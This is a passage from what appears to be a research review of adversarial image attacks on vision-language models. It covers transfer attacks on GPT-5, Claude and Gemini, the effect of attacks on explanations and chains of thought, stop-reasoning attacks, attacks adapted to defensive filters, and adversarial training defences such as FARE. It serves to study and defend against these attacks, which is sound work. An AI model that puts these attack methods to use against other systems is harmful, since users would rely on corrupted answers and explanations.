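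Human labels can help to set the threshold. Three annotators judged 300 responses from the version without queries, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic verdict at a threshold of 0.3 in 93.7% of cases. They counted 77.7% of the attacks as successful, compared with 79.3% for the automatic score. A threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds well to what the annotators accepted as a match for the target. It does not show whether the failed attacks left a correct description, which would need a separate label.

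### Defences that the attacker did not know about

A filter can appear to stop an attack only because the attacker didn't plan for it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied common filters to 50 altered images before showing them to GPT-5. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 94% of them. The rate was 90% to 96% after JPEG compression and 94% to 96% after resizing. Random noise lowered it to 68%, median filtering to 64% and pixel averaging to 56%.

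These reductions show how well the filters work against an attacker who doesn't expect them. An attacker who knew about the averaging could search for changes that survive it. They could also repeat the original attack, so they could achieve at least the same 56% on those images, apart from sampling error. For the same reason, evaluators testing models trained to resist attacks have to design the attack with the defence in mind.

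A filter can also make clean images harder to read, as Saxena and colleagues' results for blur suggest, so evaluators should report accuracy on filtered clean images as well as robust accuracy.

Closed models may process images in undisclosed ways, which makes a failed transfer attack even harder to interpret. To test whether VISTA's images still worked after such processing, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of them to the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and reported 92% success overall. That is higher than the 79% average in their main test without queries, so the images they selected may have been unusually effective. The result shows that the interfaces' processing doesn't reliably remove the changes, but it isn't a fair estimate of how often a new image would succeed.

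## What happens to explanations under attack?

An attack can ruin an explanation without changing the answer. To detect this, an evaluator has to score both the answer and the explanation on the same attacked item, which gives four possible outcomes. The example question in the table is whether the skier is wearing goggles, and the right answer is yes. An explanation counts as kept if it still gives a true reason for the original answer, even in new words or with different evidence.

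| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer kept | No harm: "Yes, a tinted lens covers the eyes" | Hidden damage: "Yes, the skier has swimming goggles on" |
| Answer changed | Visible conflict: "No, a tinted lens covers the eyes" | Matching error: "No, the eyes are bare" |

If an attack makes the explanation contradict the answer, the conflict can alert the user. If the answer and explanation are both wrong but agree with each other, a user who can't see the image gets no warning. An attack can also leave the answer correct but make the explanation false. A user who notices the false explanation may then reject the correct answer, and one who doesn't notice may act on a false detail. A test that checks only answers counts this last case as a success.

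*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) describes an attacked chest X-ray on which MedGemma-27B named a catheter correctly but placed an opacity in the right lung instead of the left. These were answers to two separate questions, but the same kind of error could appear in the explanation of a correct answer. Across six models, attacks often reduced accuracy more on questions about how objects relate than on questions about the objects themselves. Explanations frequently mention such relations, so they may fail before simple answers do, although the study did not score explanations.

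The best available counts come from a study that planted a false statement in the model's reasoning rather than attacking the image. Lyu and colleagues had a language model label 3,000 reasoning traces from ten open VLMs, each beginning with a false sentence. Of the 1,996 traces that ended in the right answer, 299 (15%) had built on the false sentence. Of the 740 that ended in the answer the false sentence implied, 690 (93%) had accepted it in their reasoning. In this setting, flawed reasoning behind a right answer was therefore fairly common, and the wrong answers very rarely conflicted with the reasoning that preceded them.

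### Reworded questions and erased objects

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks changed models' explanations on two datasets with human-written explanations, VQA-X and A-OKVQA. Its text attack replaces words in the question with near-synonyms and discards any version that a sentence encoder rates as too different in meaning from the original. In one example, a model correctly said that a woman skiing downhill was wearing goggles to protect her eyes. When the attack replaced "wearing" with "using", the model said that she was using a camera to take a photograph.

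The image attack erases an object and fills the gap with plausible background. The object must appear in the human-written explanation but not in the question or the answer, so it is unrelated to the question only in a narrow sense.

The paper mostly measures the damage by how much the model's explanation overlaps with the human-written one. On VQA-X, erasing objects gave a score of 43.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, compared with about 47 for two older attacks that alter pixels. Rewording lowered a similar score by 4% compared with making a noun plural. The paper also grades explanations for correctness, separating out the responses with right answers, where hidden damage would show up.

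| Explanations of right answers | VQA-X | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack (DR) | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Pixel attack (SSP) | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Object erased | 2.39 | 2.72 |

These scores don't establish that the explanations became contradictory. If the reference explanation mentions a dog and the attack erases the dog, a perfect model should stop mentioning it, so its explanation should overlap less with the reference. The correctness grade may have the same flaw, since the grading method was designed to compare a response with a reference text. The attack is also compared only with other attacks, and without scores for the unaltered images, nobody can tell how much the erasure lowered the grade.

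Even when no objects are erased, low overlap may only mean that the model gave a different good reason. Checking whether the explanations before and after the attack contradict each other would be a more direct test than comparing each with a third text.

The individual examples are more convincing than the averages, and they cover several of the outcomes in the table:

- Asked whether a colour photograph was old, the model correctly said no and mentioned a man's modern clothing. With the man erased it still said no, but "It is in black and white." This is clear hidden damage, because the reason is false and would support the opposite answer.
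- Asked whether a bathroom was "neat" instead of "clean", the model still said yes, but its reason was that there was a toilet and a sink. The reason is true but doesn't support the answer.
- Asked whether a stretch of water was the ocean, the model changed its answer from no to yes once a dog had been erased, while its explanation mentioned a lake. This is a visible conflict.

In a fourth example, the attack changed "Is this at an event?" to "Is this at an invitational?", and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The rewording may have changed the correct answer too, since a gathering of people in costume is an event but perhaps not an invitational. However, the model's explanation, that there were no people in the picture, was plainly false.

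To reduce these failures, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short statement of background knowledge for each question, added it to the input and retrained the model to use it. For the bathroom question, a statement that cleanliness means an absence of dirt led the model to cite the lack of dirt on the floor. Overlap scores also improved. However, the published statements for the questions reworded with "neat" and "invitational" define cleanliness and events, which suggests that GPT-4o worked from the original questions, whereas a deployed system would receive only the reworded ones. Some statements were useless, such as one about a dress that became famous online for an optical illusion. The method also doesn't address erased objects.

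The results may not carry over to current VLMs because the attacked model used DistilGPT2, a language model with about 82 million parameters. That is roughly a hundredth the size of the small open VLMs in most other studies. Yeh and colleagues leave LLaVA and Qwen-VL to future work.

### Does reasoning first protect the answer?

When a model reasons before it answers, an attacker who wants to change the answer may have to change the reasoning too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, tested whether this makes attacks harder. They ran white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255 on multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and ScienceQA. One attack targeted only the answer letter, and another targeted both the letter and the reasoning. A third, the stop-reasoning attack, pushed the model to skip its reasoning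 and give a wrong answer.

The experiment used only questions that each model answered correctly with a chain of thought, so accuracy with reasoning starts at 100% in every row. The figures are percentages.

| Model and dataset | No reasoning, clean | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer and reasoning attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
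| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 61 | 1 | 16 | 29 | 3 |
| MiniGPT4-7B, ScienceQA | 66 | 1 | 32 | 44 | 11 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, A-OKVQA | 35 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B, ScienceQA | 35 | 4 | 35 | 29 | 20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, A-OKVQA | 92 | 1 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 83 | 1 | 57 | 49 | 22 |

Reasoning helped against the answer attack in every row, but the selection of questions exaggerates the benefit. Even before the attack, OpenFlamingo answered only 35% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly without reasoning. Under attack, its accuracy fell to about a tenth of its starting level both with and without reasoning. LLaVA did benefit greatly from reasoning on the same dataset, with an accuracy under attack of 36%, compared with 1% without reasoning.

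The stop-reasoning attack removed most but not all of this protection, as the paper's conclusion suggests. Accuracy in the last column is still higher than without reasoning. On ScienceQA, for example, LLaVA kept 22% of its answers instead of 1%.

Some of the remaining protection may be due to a weak attack. Generating new reasoning at every step of the search would have been slow, so Wang and colleagues updated it only every ten steps and tested the answer against the old reasoning in between. They also stopped the search as soon as the answer looked wrong given the old reasoning, even if the model then wrote new reasoning and answered correctly. Both choices weaken the attack most when the model writes a lot before answering. MiniGPT4's results also suggest a weak attack, because adding the reasoning as a target made the attack less successful.

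On simpler questions, reasoning gave almost no protection. When the task was to name the subject of a photograph from 4, 8 or 16 options, MiniGPT4's accuracy under the answer attack was at most 4% with reasoning and 0% without it.

### Which parts of the reasoning change

Although the answer attack did not target the reasoning, the reasoning changed in 100% of successful attacks on MiniGPT4, 98% on LLaVA and 84% on OpenFlamingo. These figures need a random-noise control for comparison.

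Wang and colleagues also examined 100 responses per model under the attack on both answer and reasoning, and classified changes in the reasoning as key or trivial. A change is key if it affects words needed to work out the answer. If the answer depends on the word "books", replacing that word is a key change, while redescribing the rest of the scene is trivial. Successful attacks usually came with key changes, while failed attacks usually changed the reasoning only trivially or not at all.

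Most successful attacks were therefore matching errors. In one case, the model described a panda's black eye patches as sunglasses and classified the animal as a monkey. Wang and colleagues see such reasoning as a way to understand why the model went wrong. The reasoning shows how the model described the image, but the study didn't test whether that description led to the answer.

The stop-reasoning attack can also make the model give no explanation at all. A user who asked for reasoning and got none has reason to be suspicious, but Wang and colleagues report that treating missing reasoning as a sign of attack causes many false alarms, since models also skip it for simple images.

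### Later tests of reasoning

Later results also suggest that reasoning alone gives limited protection. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) took 200 photographs that other researchers had altered using surrogate models, and asked VLMs to name the subject of each with and without a chain of thought. Two of the models, FARE and Delta2, are versions of LLaVA-1.5 that had undergone adversarial training on images altered to cause errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent, without and then with reasoning.

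| Model | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |
| FARE | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked images only if the model was already robust, but the evidence for such a sharp distinction is thin. They required a p-value below 0.01, which LLaVA-1.5 (0.042) and Qwen (0.013) narrowly missed. LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5 points and FARE gained 9.5, a difference of six photographs. A safer conclusion is that reasoning never made up for the damage from attacks in the three models without adversarial training. The paper also cites an earlier result for OpenAI's o1, in which much longer reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

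In one example, InternVL3.5 received an attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. It wrote in its reasoning that the snout was absent, then gave the wrong answer. After adversarial training of its encoder, the same model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly.

Some models also reason with the image itself, by cropping the region that seems most relevant and looking at it again. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested this approach against eight kinds of ordinary image damage and four white-box attacks. Cropping usually raised accuracy, even on damaged images, but the average loss relative to clean accuracy was 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without. Xu and colleagues trace the larger loss to the crops. A crop also serves as an explanation, since it shows the user where the model looked, so a misplaced crop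 harms both the answer and the explanation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model's internal zoom and highlight operations failed to recover the evidence from a barely altered image.

### Moving a heatmap while keeping the prediction

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, tried to change CLIP's explanations without changing its predictions. CLIP classifies an image by finding the label that matches it best. Comparing a label with each patch of the image gives a heatmap, which serves as the explanation. In one example, they wanted CLIP to still choose "bench" while its heatmap shifted towards patches that match "ground". The paper calls the attack grey-box, but it is white-box because it needs the model's gradients.

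The main measure is the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack:

overlap = patches in both sets / patches in either set

If both sets are the same size, the share of top patches that stay in the top set is 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap). The ranges below cover three versions of CLIP.

| Dataset | Overlap | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
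| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

Even on ImageNet, well over half of the top patches stayed where they were, and on Flickr30k the heatmap hardly moved. The paper's claim that an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily" is much stronger than these averages support. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with random noise, which might move some of the top patches by itself.

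A test of the attack's components adds to this doubt. Babadi and Karimipour report that without the component meant to move the heatmap, the attack leaves the heatmap almost unchanged. But that version had the lowest overlap of the three they tried (0.72, against 0.79 for the full attack), so by their own measure it moved the heatmap the most.

The evidence that predictions stayed the same is also incomplete. The paper reports that, across the datasets, no label's probability changed by more than about 0.004 on average. But small shifts can still change the predicted label. In a separate comparison on two examples, standard attacks changed CLIP's prediction while shifting probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The new attack kept the label in both examples, but the paper doesn't report how often it did so across the full datasets.

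### Why CLIP heatmaps don't settle the question for text

CLIP's explanation is a heatmap rather than text. The heatmap comes from a fixed calculation on the image patches, so anything that changes the patches' vectors can change it directly. In a VLM, the language model processes those vectors further before generating text, and this processing may cancel a disturbance or amplify it.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a disturbed image representation need not produce disturbed text. They altered 200 photographs to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." Where image features enter the language model, the features had moved towards "coconut" whether or not the attack worked. By the last layer, they were still closer to "coconut" than with clean images when the attack had worked, but further away when it had failed. The study can't show that the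 language model alone decides the outcome, because it covers one model and one target phrase, and the images were grouped partly by how well the attack on the encoder had gone.

Conversely, a heatmap might stay on the skier's face while the text describes the wrong kind of goggles, because a heatmap shows only a location, not what is there.

### Scoring answers and explanations together

A joint test needs few new tools. Zhao and colleagues already combine accuracy with reasoning-answer consistency on the same items when they plant false text, and an evaluator can do much the same with attacked images:

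1. Collect an answer and an explanation for each clean image, and keep the items where the answer is right and the explanation sound. Report how many items this removes.
2. Make two altered copies of each image with the same budget, one with random noise and one with an attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin use such a noise control, and their attack doesn't depend on the question, so every question about an image gets the same altered copy.
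3. Run at least one attack that aims to change the answer and one that aims to change the explanation while keeping the answer. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to cause hidden damage, so the first attack alone would understate it.
4. Score the answer against the known answer. Separately, have a judge check whether the explanation's claims are true and whether they support the original answer. Show the judge the clean image, because the altered one might fool the judge as well.
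5. Have people label a sample from each condition to check the judge.
6. Report the number of items with each outcome, including missing explanations. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole images instead of single questions, because questions about the same image tend to fail together.

In an invented example, 700 items start with a right answer and a sound explanation.

| Outcome | Random noise | Attack |
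|---|---|---|
| No harm | 630 | 110 |
| Hidden damage | 28 | 60 |
| Visible conflict | 7 | 25 |
| Matching error | 35 | 480 |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 0 | 25 |

Under attack, 170 of the 700 answers (24%) are still right, but only 110 (16%) are both right and soundly explained. The other 60 have hidden damage. They make up 35% of the right answers under attack, compared with 4% (28 answers) under random noise. The raw counts make the difference look much smaller because the attack leaves far fewer right answers to damage.

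### Comparisons still to be made

No published study appears to have run this full test on current large VLMs. Studies of recent attacks on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini evaluated captions and answers, not explanations. There also appears to be no version of Babadi and Karimipour's experiment for written explanations, in which an image attack would preserve a VLM's answer but make its stated reason false. Evidence of such hidden damage in current models therefore comes mainly from planted text and isolated examples.

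No one has compared chains of thought with post-hoc explanations on the same attacked images. Attacking a chain of thought may also affect the answer, while a post-hoc explanation might be easier to change without affecting it. A fair comparison would adapt the attack to each format, because the stop-reasoning attack changed the results for older models considerably.

Two further experiments would need fairly few resources with open models. One would record the heatmap and the written explanation for the same attacked image, to find out whether they fail together. The other would repeat Yeh and colleagues' object removal on a current VLM, erase an unrelated object as a control, and use a judge to check for contradictions instead of overlap with a reference. Responses from either experiment could then go to people who can't see the images, to measure how often a damaged explanation makes them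 reject a right answer.

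## What changes with model size and generation

A developer can scale up a VLM by using a larger language model, a larger vision encoder, or more training data. A new generation in a model family usually changes all three, along with the training method, so a better score doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Comparing sizes fairly

Fox and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy under attack than LLaVA-1.5-13B, but the models differ in several ways. LLaVA has the larger language model, with 13 billion parameters against 8 billion. Llama has the larger vision encoder, and Meta trained Llama on about 6 billion image-text pairs, thousands of times as many examples as the original LLaVA was trained on. Clean accuracy also differed widely, at 87.4% for LLaVA and 42.8% for Llama. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full dataset, so the test setup probably put it at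 a disadvantage. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Comparisons of open and closed models under misleading text have the same weakness.

A fair test of size compares two models from the same family with the same training data. The evaluator uses the same prompts and the same images at the same resolution for both, and attacks both with the same budget and number of steps. In a white-box test, the evaluator must compute the altered images separately for each model, because reusing one model's images on the other would give the second model an easier transfer test.

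Numerical precision matters too, since developers often compress large models to fit on small devices. The limit on response length also matters, because a model that writes more may hit it before reaching a conclusion.

### Reasoning-answer consistency

The best available comparison by size comes from Cao and colleagues' baseline models, which they trained with RLVR that rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Within each Qwen family, the vision encoder is the same size, so the larger models mainly have a larger language model. The table shows accuracy followed by the inconsistency rate, both in per cent.

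| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 68.1 / 17.8 | 77.5 / 9.6 | 76.0 / 10.4 | 77.8 / 8.1 |
| MathVision | 15.4 / 47.0 | 17.5 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 25.5 | 13.0 / 15.8 |
| MathVista | 46.1 / 74.9 | 58.7 / 16.1 | 59.4 / 10.1 | 67.9 / 9.9 |
| PuzzleVQA | 51.1 / 100 | 77.0 / 30.2 | 65.5 / 32.7 | 76.1 / 16.3 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 29.4 / 96.6 | 26.7 / 16.5 | 28.8 / 31.5 | 31.3 / 12.5 |

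The larger Qwen2-VL model was more consistent on all five benchmarks. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model was clearly more consistent on four, but on MathVista the rate barely changed, from 10.05% to 9.89%. Each figure comes from one trained model, so some of the smaller differences may not recur if the models were retrained.

On AlgoPuzzleVQA, Qwen2-VL-7B's reasoning matched its answers much more often than Qwen2-VL-2B's did, with an inconsistency rate 80 percentage points lower. The larger model's accuracy was slightly lower, so better answers don't explain the improvement in consistency.

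Part of the explanation may be that the smallest model hardly reasoned. Its inconsistency rate on PuzzleVQA was 100%, although it answered half the questions correctly. Even randomly chosen conclusions would sometimes match the answers, so contradictions alone are unlikely to produce a rate of 100%. More likely, the judge seldom found a conclusion in the reasoning. If the reported rate counts responses without a conclusion as inconsistent, they account for most of the 100%. If it excludes them, as it seems to for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, the 100% may be based on very few responses.

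Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or vacuous reasoning, which would also explain why rewarding consistency during training left this model's rate at 99.9%. The fall from 2B to 7B therefore combines two changes that the published rates don't separate, since the larger model states a conclusion more often and may also contradict itself less.

On MathVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The maths tasks limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the 7B model more often and would help explain why so many of its responses had no conclusion.

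In the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more consistent than the older Qwen2-VL-7B on four benchmarks and less consistent on MathVision. But the newer 3B model was more consistent than the older 7B model only on MathVista, so a newer generation did not generally make up for a smaller size.

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer before explaining, then to explain before answering, and measured how often the two answers agreed. According to the abstract, only larger models reason reliably when the explanation comes first. However, the study tested two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it can't support a conclusion about scale.

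The paper compares two model families from different years, and the newer model was not always the more consistent. On the easier questions in A-OKVQA, Qwen's answers agreed across the two orders 91.5% of the time and LLaVA's 82.2%. On recognising that a statement contradicted an image, LLaVA's agreement was higher (63.5% against 58.1%). LLaVA also reached 98.7% agreement on one set of Winoground questions, which ask which of two images fits a caption, because it nearly always chose the first image, and its accuracy on that set was 0.8%.

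Training had a much larger effect than the choice of model. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on explanations in both orders, without changing model size, agreement on the contradiction items rose to 93.5% for Qwen and 92.4% for LLaVA.

The study treats disagreement between the two orders as evidence that explanations don't contribute to the answer. That inference is doubtful, because if explanations had no effect, the answers would be the same in both orders. Some of the disagreement also came from formatting, since Qwen sometimes wrote "None of the options provided" when it had to explain first.

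A test of negation gives some evidence about cross-input consistency. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared SmolVLM2-500M with Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4-bit precision. After a model had correctly named something in a COCO photograph, it was asked whether that thing was absent. The small model wrongly said yes in every trial, contradicting its earlier answer, while the larger one did so in 14%. A model that agreed with any question would also fail every trial. The two models differ in design and precision as well as size, and on VQAv2 the overall gap between them across four kinds of negation question was not statistically significant.

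For models of up to 7 billion parameters, a larger model in the same family usually gives reasoning that fits its answer better. Cao and colleagues tested nothing larger, and the result on MathVista was flat, so whether the trend holds for bigger models still needs to be measured.

### White-box attacks

Fox and colleagues cite *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) as showing that neither a larger language model nor a higher input resolution makes a VLM more robust. The paper compares LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. This is a much fairer test of size than most, because both models use the same CLIP encoder at 336×336 pixels. The researchers attacked 1,000 examples from each dataset with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, using both PGD and Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size.

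The first four rows of the table show accuracy in per cent. The last two show CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human captions and can exceed 100.

| Dataset | 7B, clean | 13B, clean | 7B, PGD / Auto-PGD | 13B, PGD / Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 70.0 | 75.4 | 27.1 / 26.7 | 34.5 / 33.6 |
| OK-VQA | 59.2 | 62.9 | 20.5 / 15.7 | 15.7 / 23.1 |
| TextVQA | 36.7 | 40.0 | 10.1 / 8.1 | 9.1 / 10.5 |
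| VizWiz | 39.9 | 41.2 | 22.7 / 9.3 | 23.6 / 7.5 |
| COCO captions | 119.0 | 123.7 | 22.8 / 12.5 | 14.6 / 7.0 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.2 | 77.6 | 13.9 / 7.2 | 9.0 / 4.4 |

Under Auto-PGD, the larger model did better on three datasets and worse on three, and both models lost more than half of their clean score on every dataset. The larger model's lead on OK-VQA is probably an artefact, because it scored higher there under Auto-PGD than under PGD, although Auto-PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. The two models tie at 15.7% on OK-VQA if each model's lower score from the two attacks is used.

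The lead of nearly 7 points on VQAv2 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may not reflect robustness to the altered image. A larger language model may be better at guessing an answer from the question alone. Testing both models without images would help settle this.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the encoder's output before it reaches the language model, so a larger language model receives the same damaged information.

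The results for higher resolution are more favourable than the summary suggests. Raising CLIP's input from 224×224 to 336×336 pixels improved scores under Auto-PGD on five of the six datasets, for example from 10.1% to 15.7% on OK-VQA. Raising SigLIP's from 224×224 to 384×384 improved three scores and lowered three. The attacker had the same per-pixel budget at the higher resolution but more values to alter (2.25 times as many for CLIP). Any benefit from resolution was small compared with the damage from the attack.

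The study compared encoders with different training but did not vary the size of a single encoder. CLIP and SigLIP, trained on large collections of web images and captions, held up better against a weak one-step attack than DINOv2 or an encoder trained on ImageNet. On COCO captions, the one-step scores ranged from 69 to 94, but under Auto-PGD all four fell below 8. The encoders differ in training objective as well as data, so the amount of data may not explain even the difference under the weak attack.

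Adding a second encoder gave little protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a model with both DINOv2 and CLIP, then attacked only the image that went to DINOv2. CLIP still received the clean image, yet the score on COCO captions fell from 114 to 6.

These results also show why comparisons between models need equally strong attacks. LLaVA-1.5-13B kept 79.0% accuracy on VQA v2 at 8/255 in Fox and colleagues' test, while a 13B model of the same design kept 33.6% here. The studies used different samples and scoring rules, but the attack probably accounts for much of the gap, since Fox and colleagues used at most 30 steps at any budget. Their Llama model was more accurate at 16/255 (36.2%) than at 8/255 (33.0%), which also suggests that the attack was weak.

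A larger language model therefore does not reliably protect against white-box attacks, at least between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Large-scale adversarial pretraining of the encoder is a separate question, because it changes both what the encoder learns to do and how much data it is trained on.

### Transfer attacks

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested two generations of small OpenAI models on 5,000 image-caption pairs. Each attack was computed on another model, ALBEF, and replaced one word of the caption and altered the image by at most 2/255. Three of the attacks are older methods, and SimVLA is the paper's own. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

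| Attack | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 69.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 47.4 |
| DRA | 61.5 | 61.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 |
| SA-AET | 62.0 | 61.4 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| SimVLA | 72.8 | 72.4 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

All four attacks succeeded much less often on the GPT-5 models. Size made almost no difference within the GPT-4.1 series, but within the GPT-5 series each attack succeeded more often on the larger model, mini. Success rates for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed by less than two points under every attack.

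The success criterion makes these numbers hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues asked each model whether the altered caption matched the altered image, and counted the attack as successful if the model replied "mismatch". But changing a word can make a caption false. If "a skier in goggles" becomes "a skier in gloves" and the skier's hands are bare, "mismatch" is the right answer, yet the attack still counts as successful.

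GPT-5 mini may therefore have a higher rate than GPT-5 nano because it is better at detecting the changed word. Similarly, the generations may differ only because the GPT-5 models were more likely to follow the prompt's instruction to overlook minor discrepancies.

Other results in the paper suggest that changing the word has more effect than changing the pixels. In a test of image-text matching with CLIP, changing a word broke 29% of previously correct matches, while changing only the image broke 8%. An evaluator could separate the two effects by showing each VLM four versions of every image-text pair: unaltered, with only the word changed, with only the image changed, and with both changed. People would also need to label which altered captions were still true.

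Newer models did not improve steadily either. On the first 1,000 pairs, SimVLA's success rate was 56.4% against GPT-5.4 and 45.2% against GPT-5.5. The rate against GPT-5.4 is higher than against either of the older GPT-5 models, though those two were tested on the full set of pairs.

Attacks that alter only the image avoid the problem with captions. In the tests by Nie and colleagues at 16/255, Qwen3.5-397B was almost as vulnerable as Qwen3-VL-8B, although it is about fifty times larger and a generation newer. On this evidence, neither size nor generation reliably protects against transfer attacks. The large gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may be real, but confirming it requires a test in which "mismatch" is always the wrong answer.

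### Ordinary damage

Erol also tested whether blur affects small and compressed models more. The test used 100 images on which both SmolVLM2-500M and the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B had originally been right. After a moderate blur, each model got three wrong.

The larger model was also the compressed one, so this result doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Erol ran two more models at 16-bit precision to separate the effects of size and compression. The reported figures imply that the uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nothing and that Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost about four points. Compression may therefore have cancelled out an advantage of size.

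However, all of these differences amount to three or four images. For a loss of three in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 points. Reliably telling a loss of 3 points from a loss of 6 would take roughly 750 images per model. The experiment also covered only one setting of one kind of damage. It is still unknown whether larger models are more robust to ordinary damage. An evaluator could find out fairly cheaply by testing several sizes from one family, at the same precision, on a broad set of damage types.

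## Training and preprocessing against adversarial images

A larger language model does not reliably protect a VLM against altered images, so defenders need other methods. The change to the model that takes the least compute is replacing its vision encoder with one trained to resist attacks. Retraining the VLM around such an encoder takes more compute. Defenders can also leave the model unchanged and add random noise to each image before the model processes it.

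### Replacing only the encoder

In adversarial training, the developer alternates between finding the most harmful change to each training image within a set limit and adjusting the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered images.

TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2022) applied this to CLIP's image encoder, with captions such as "A photo of a dog" as the labels. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, z the altered image, tₖ the caption for class k and y the right class, the loss is:

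TeCoA loss = −log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ)))]

The attack chooses z to raise this loss, and training changes φ to lower it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the features of anything else. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so training can change that length freely, but LLaVA's language model was trained on vectors of the original length.

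Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It compares the new encoder's output for the altered image with the original CLIP's output, φ₀, for the clean one:

FARE loss = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The unaltered image x is one of the permitted values of z, so a low loss also keeps the features of clean images close to CLIP's. The language model still receives roughly the features it was trained on, so a developer can replace the encoder without retraining anything else. Training FARE took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

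The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean images and then under a white-box attack at 4/255. COCO scores are CIDEr, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder (training budget) | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 → 35.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 | 20.7 → 9.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.7 → 23.0 | 31.9 → 9.1 |
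| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 | 27.6 → 10.9 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack, TeCoA did slightly better on VQAv2. Training against larger perturbations increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy further. The drop was largest for reading text, where FARE trained at 4/255 scored a quarter lower than CLIP.

Two proposals from July 2026 refine this approach. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss to FARE's. This loss pulls the altered image's vector towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The paper describes its method, DAFT, as the first to use descriptive captions in this way, although *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) had already proposed text-guided adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP.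 On images attacked at 4/255, DAFT beat FARE by 2.1 CIDEr points on captions and 0.9 percentage points on questions, but on clean images it was 1.9 and 0.6 points worse.

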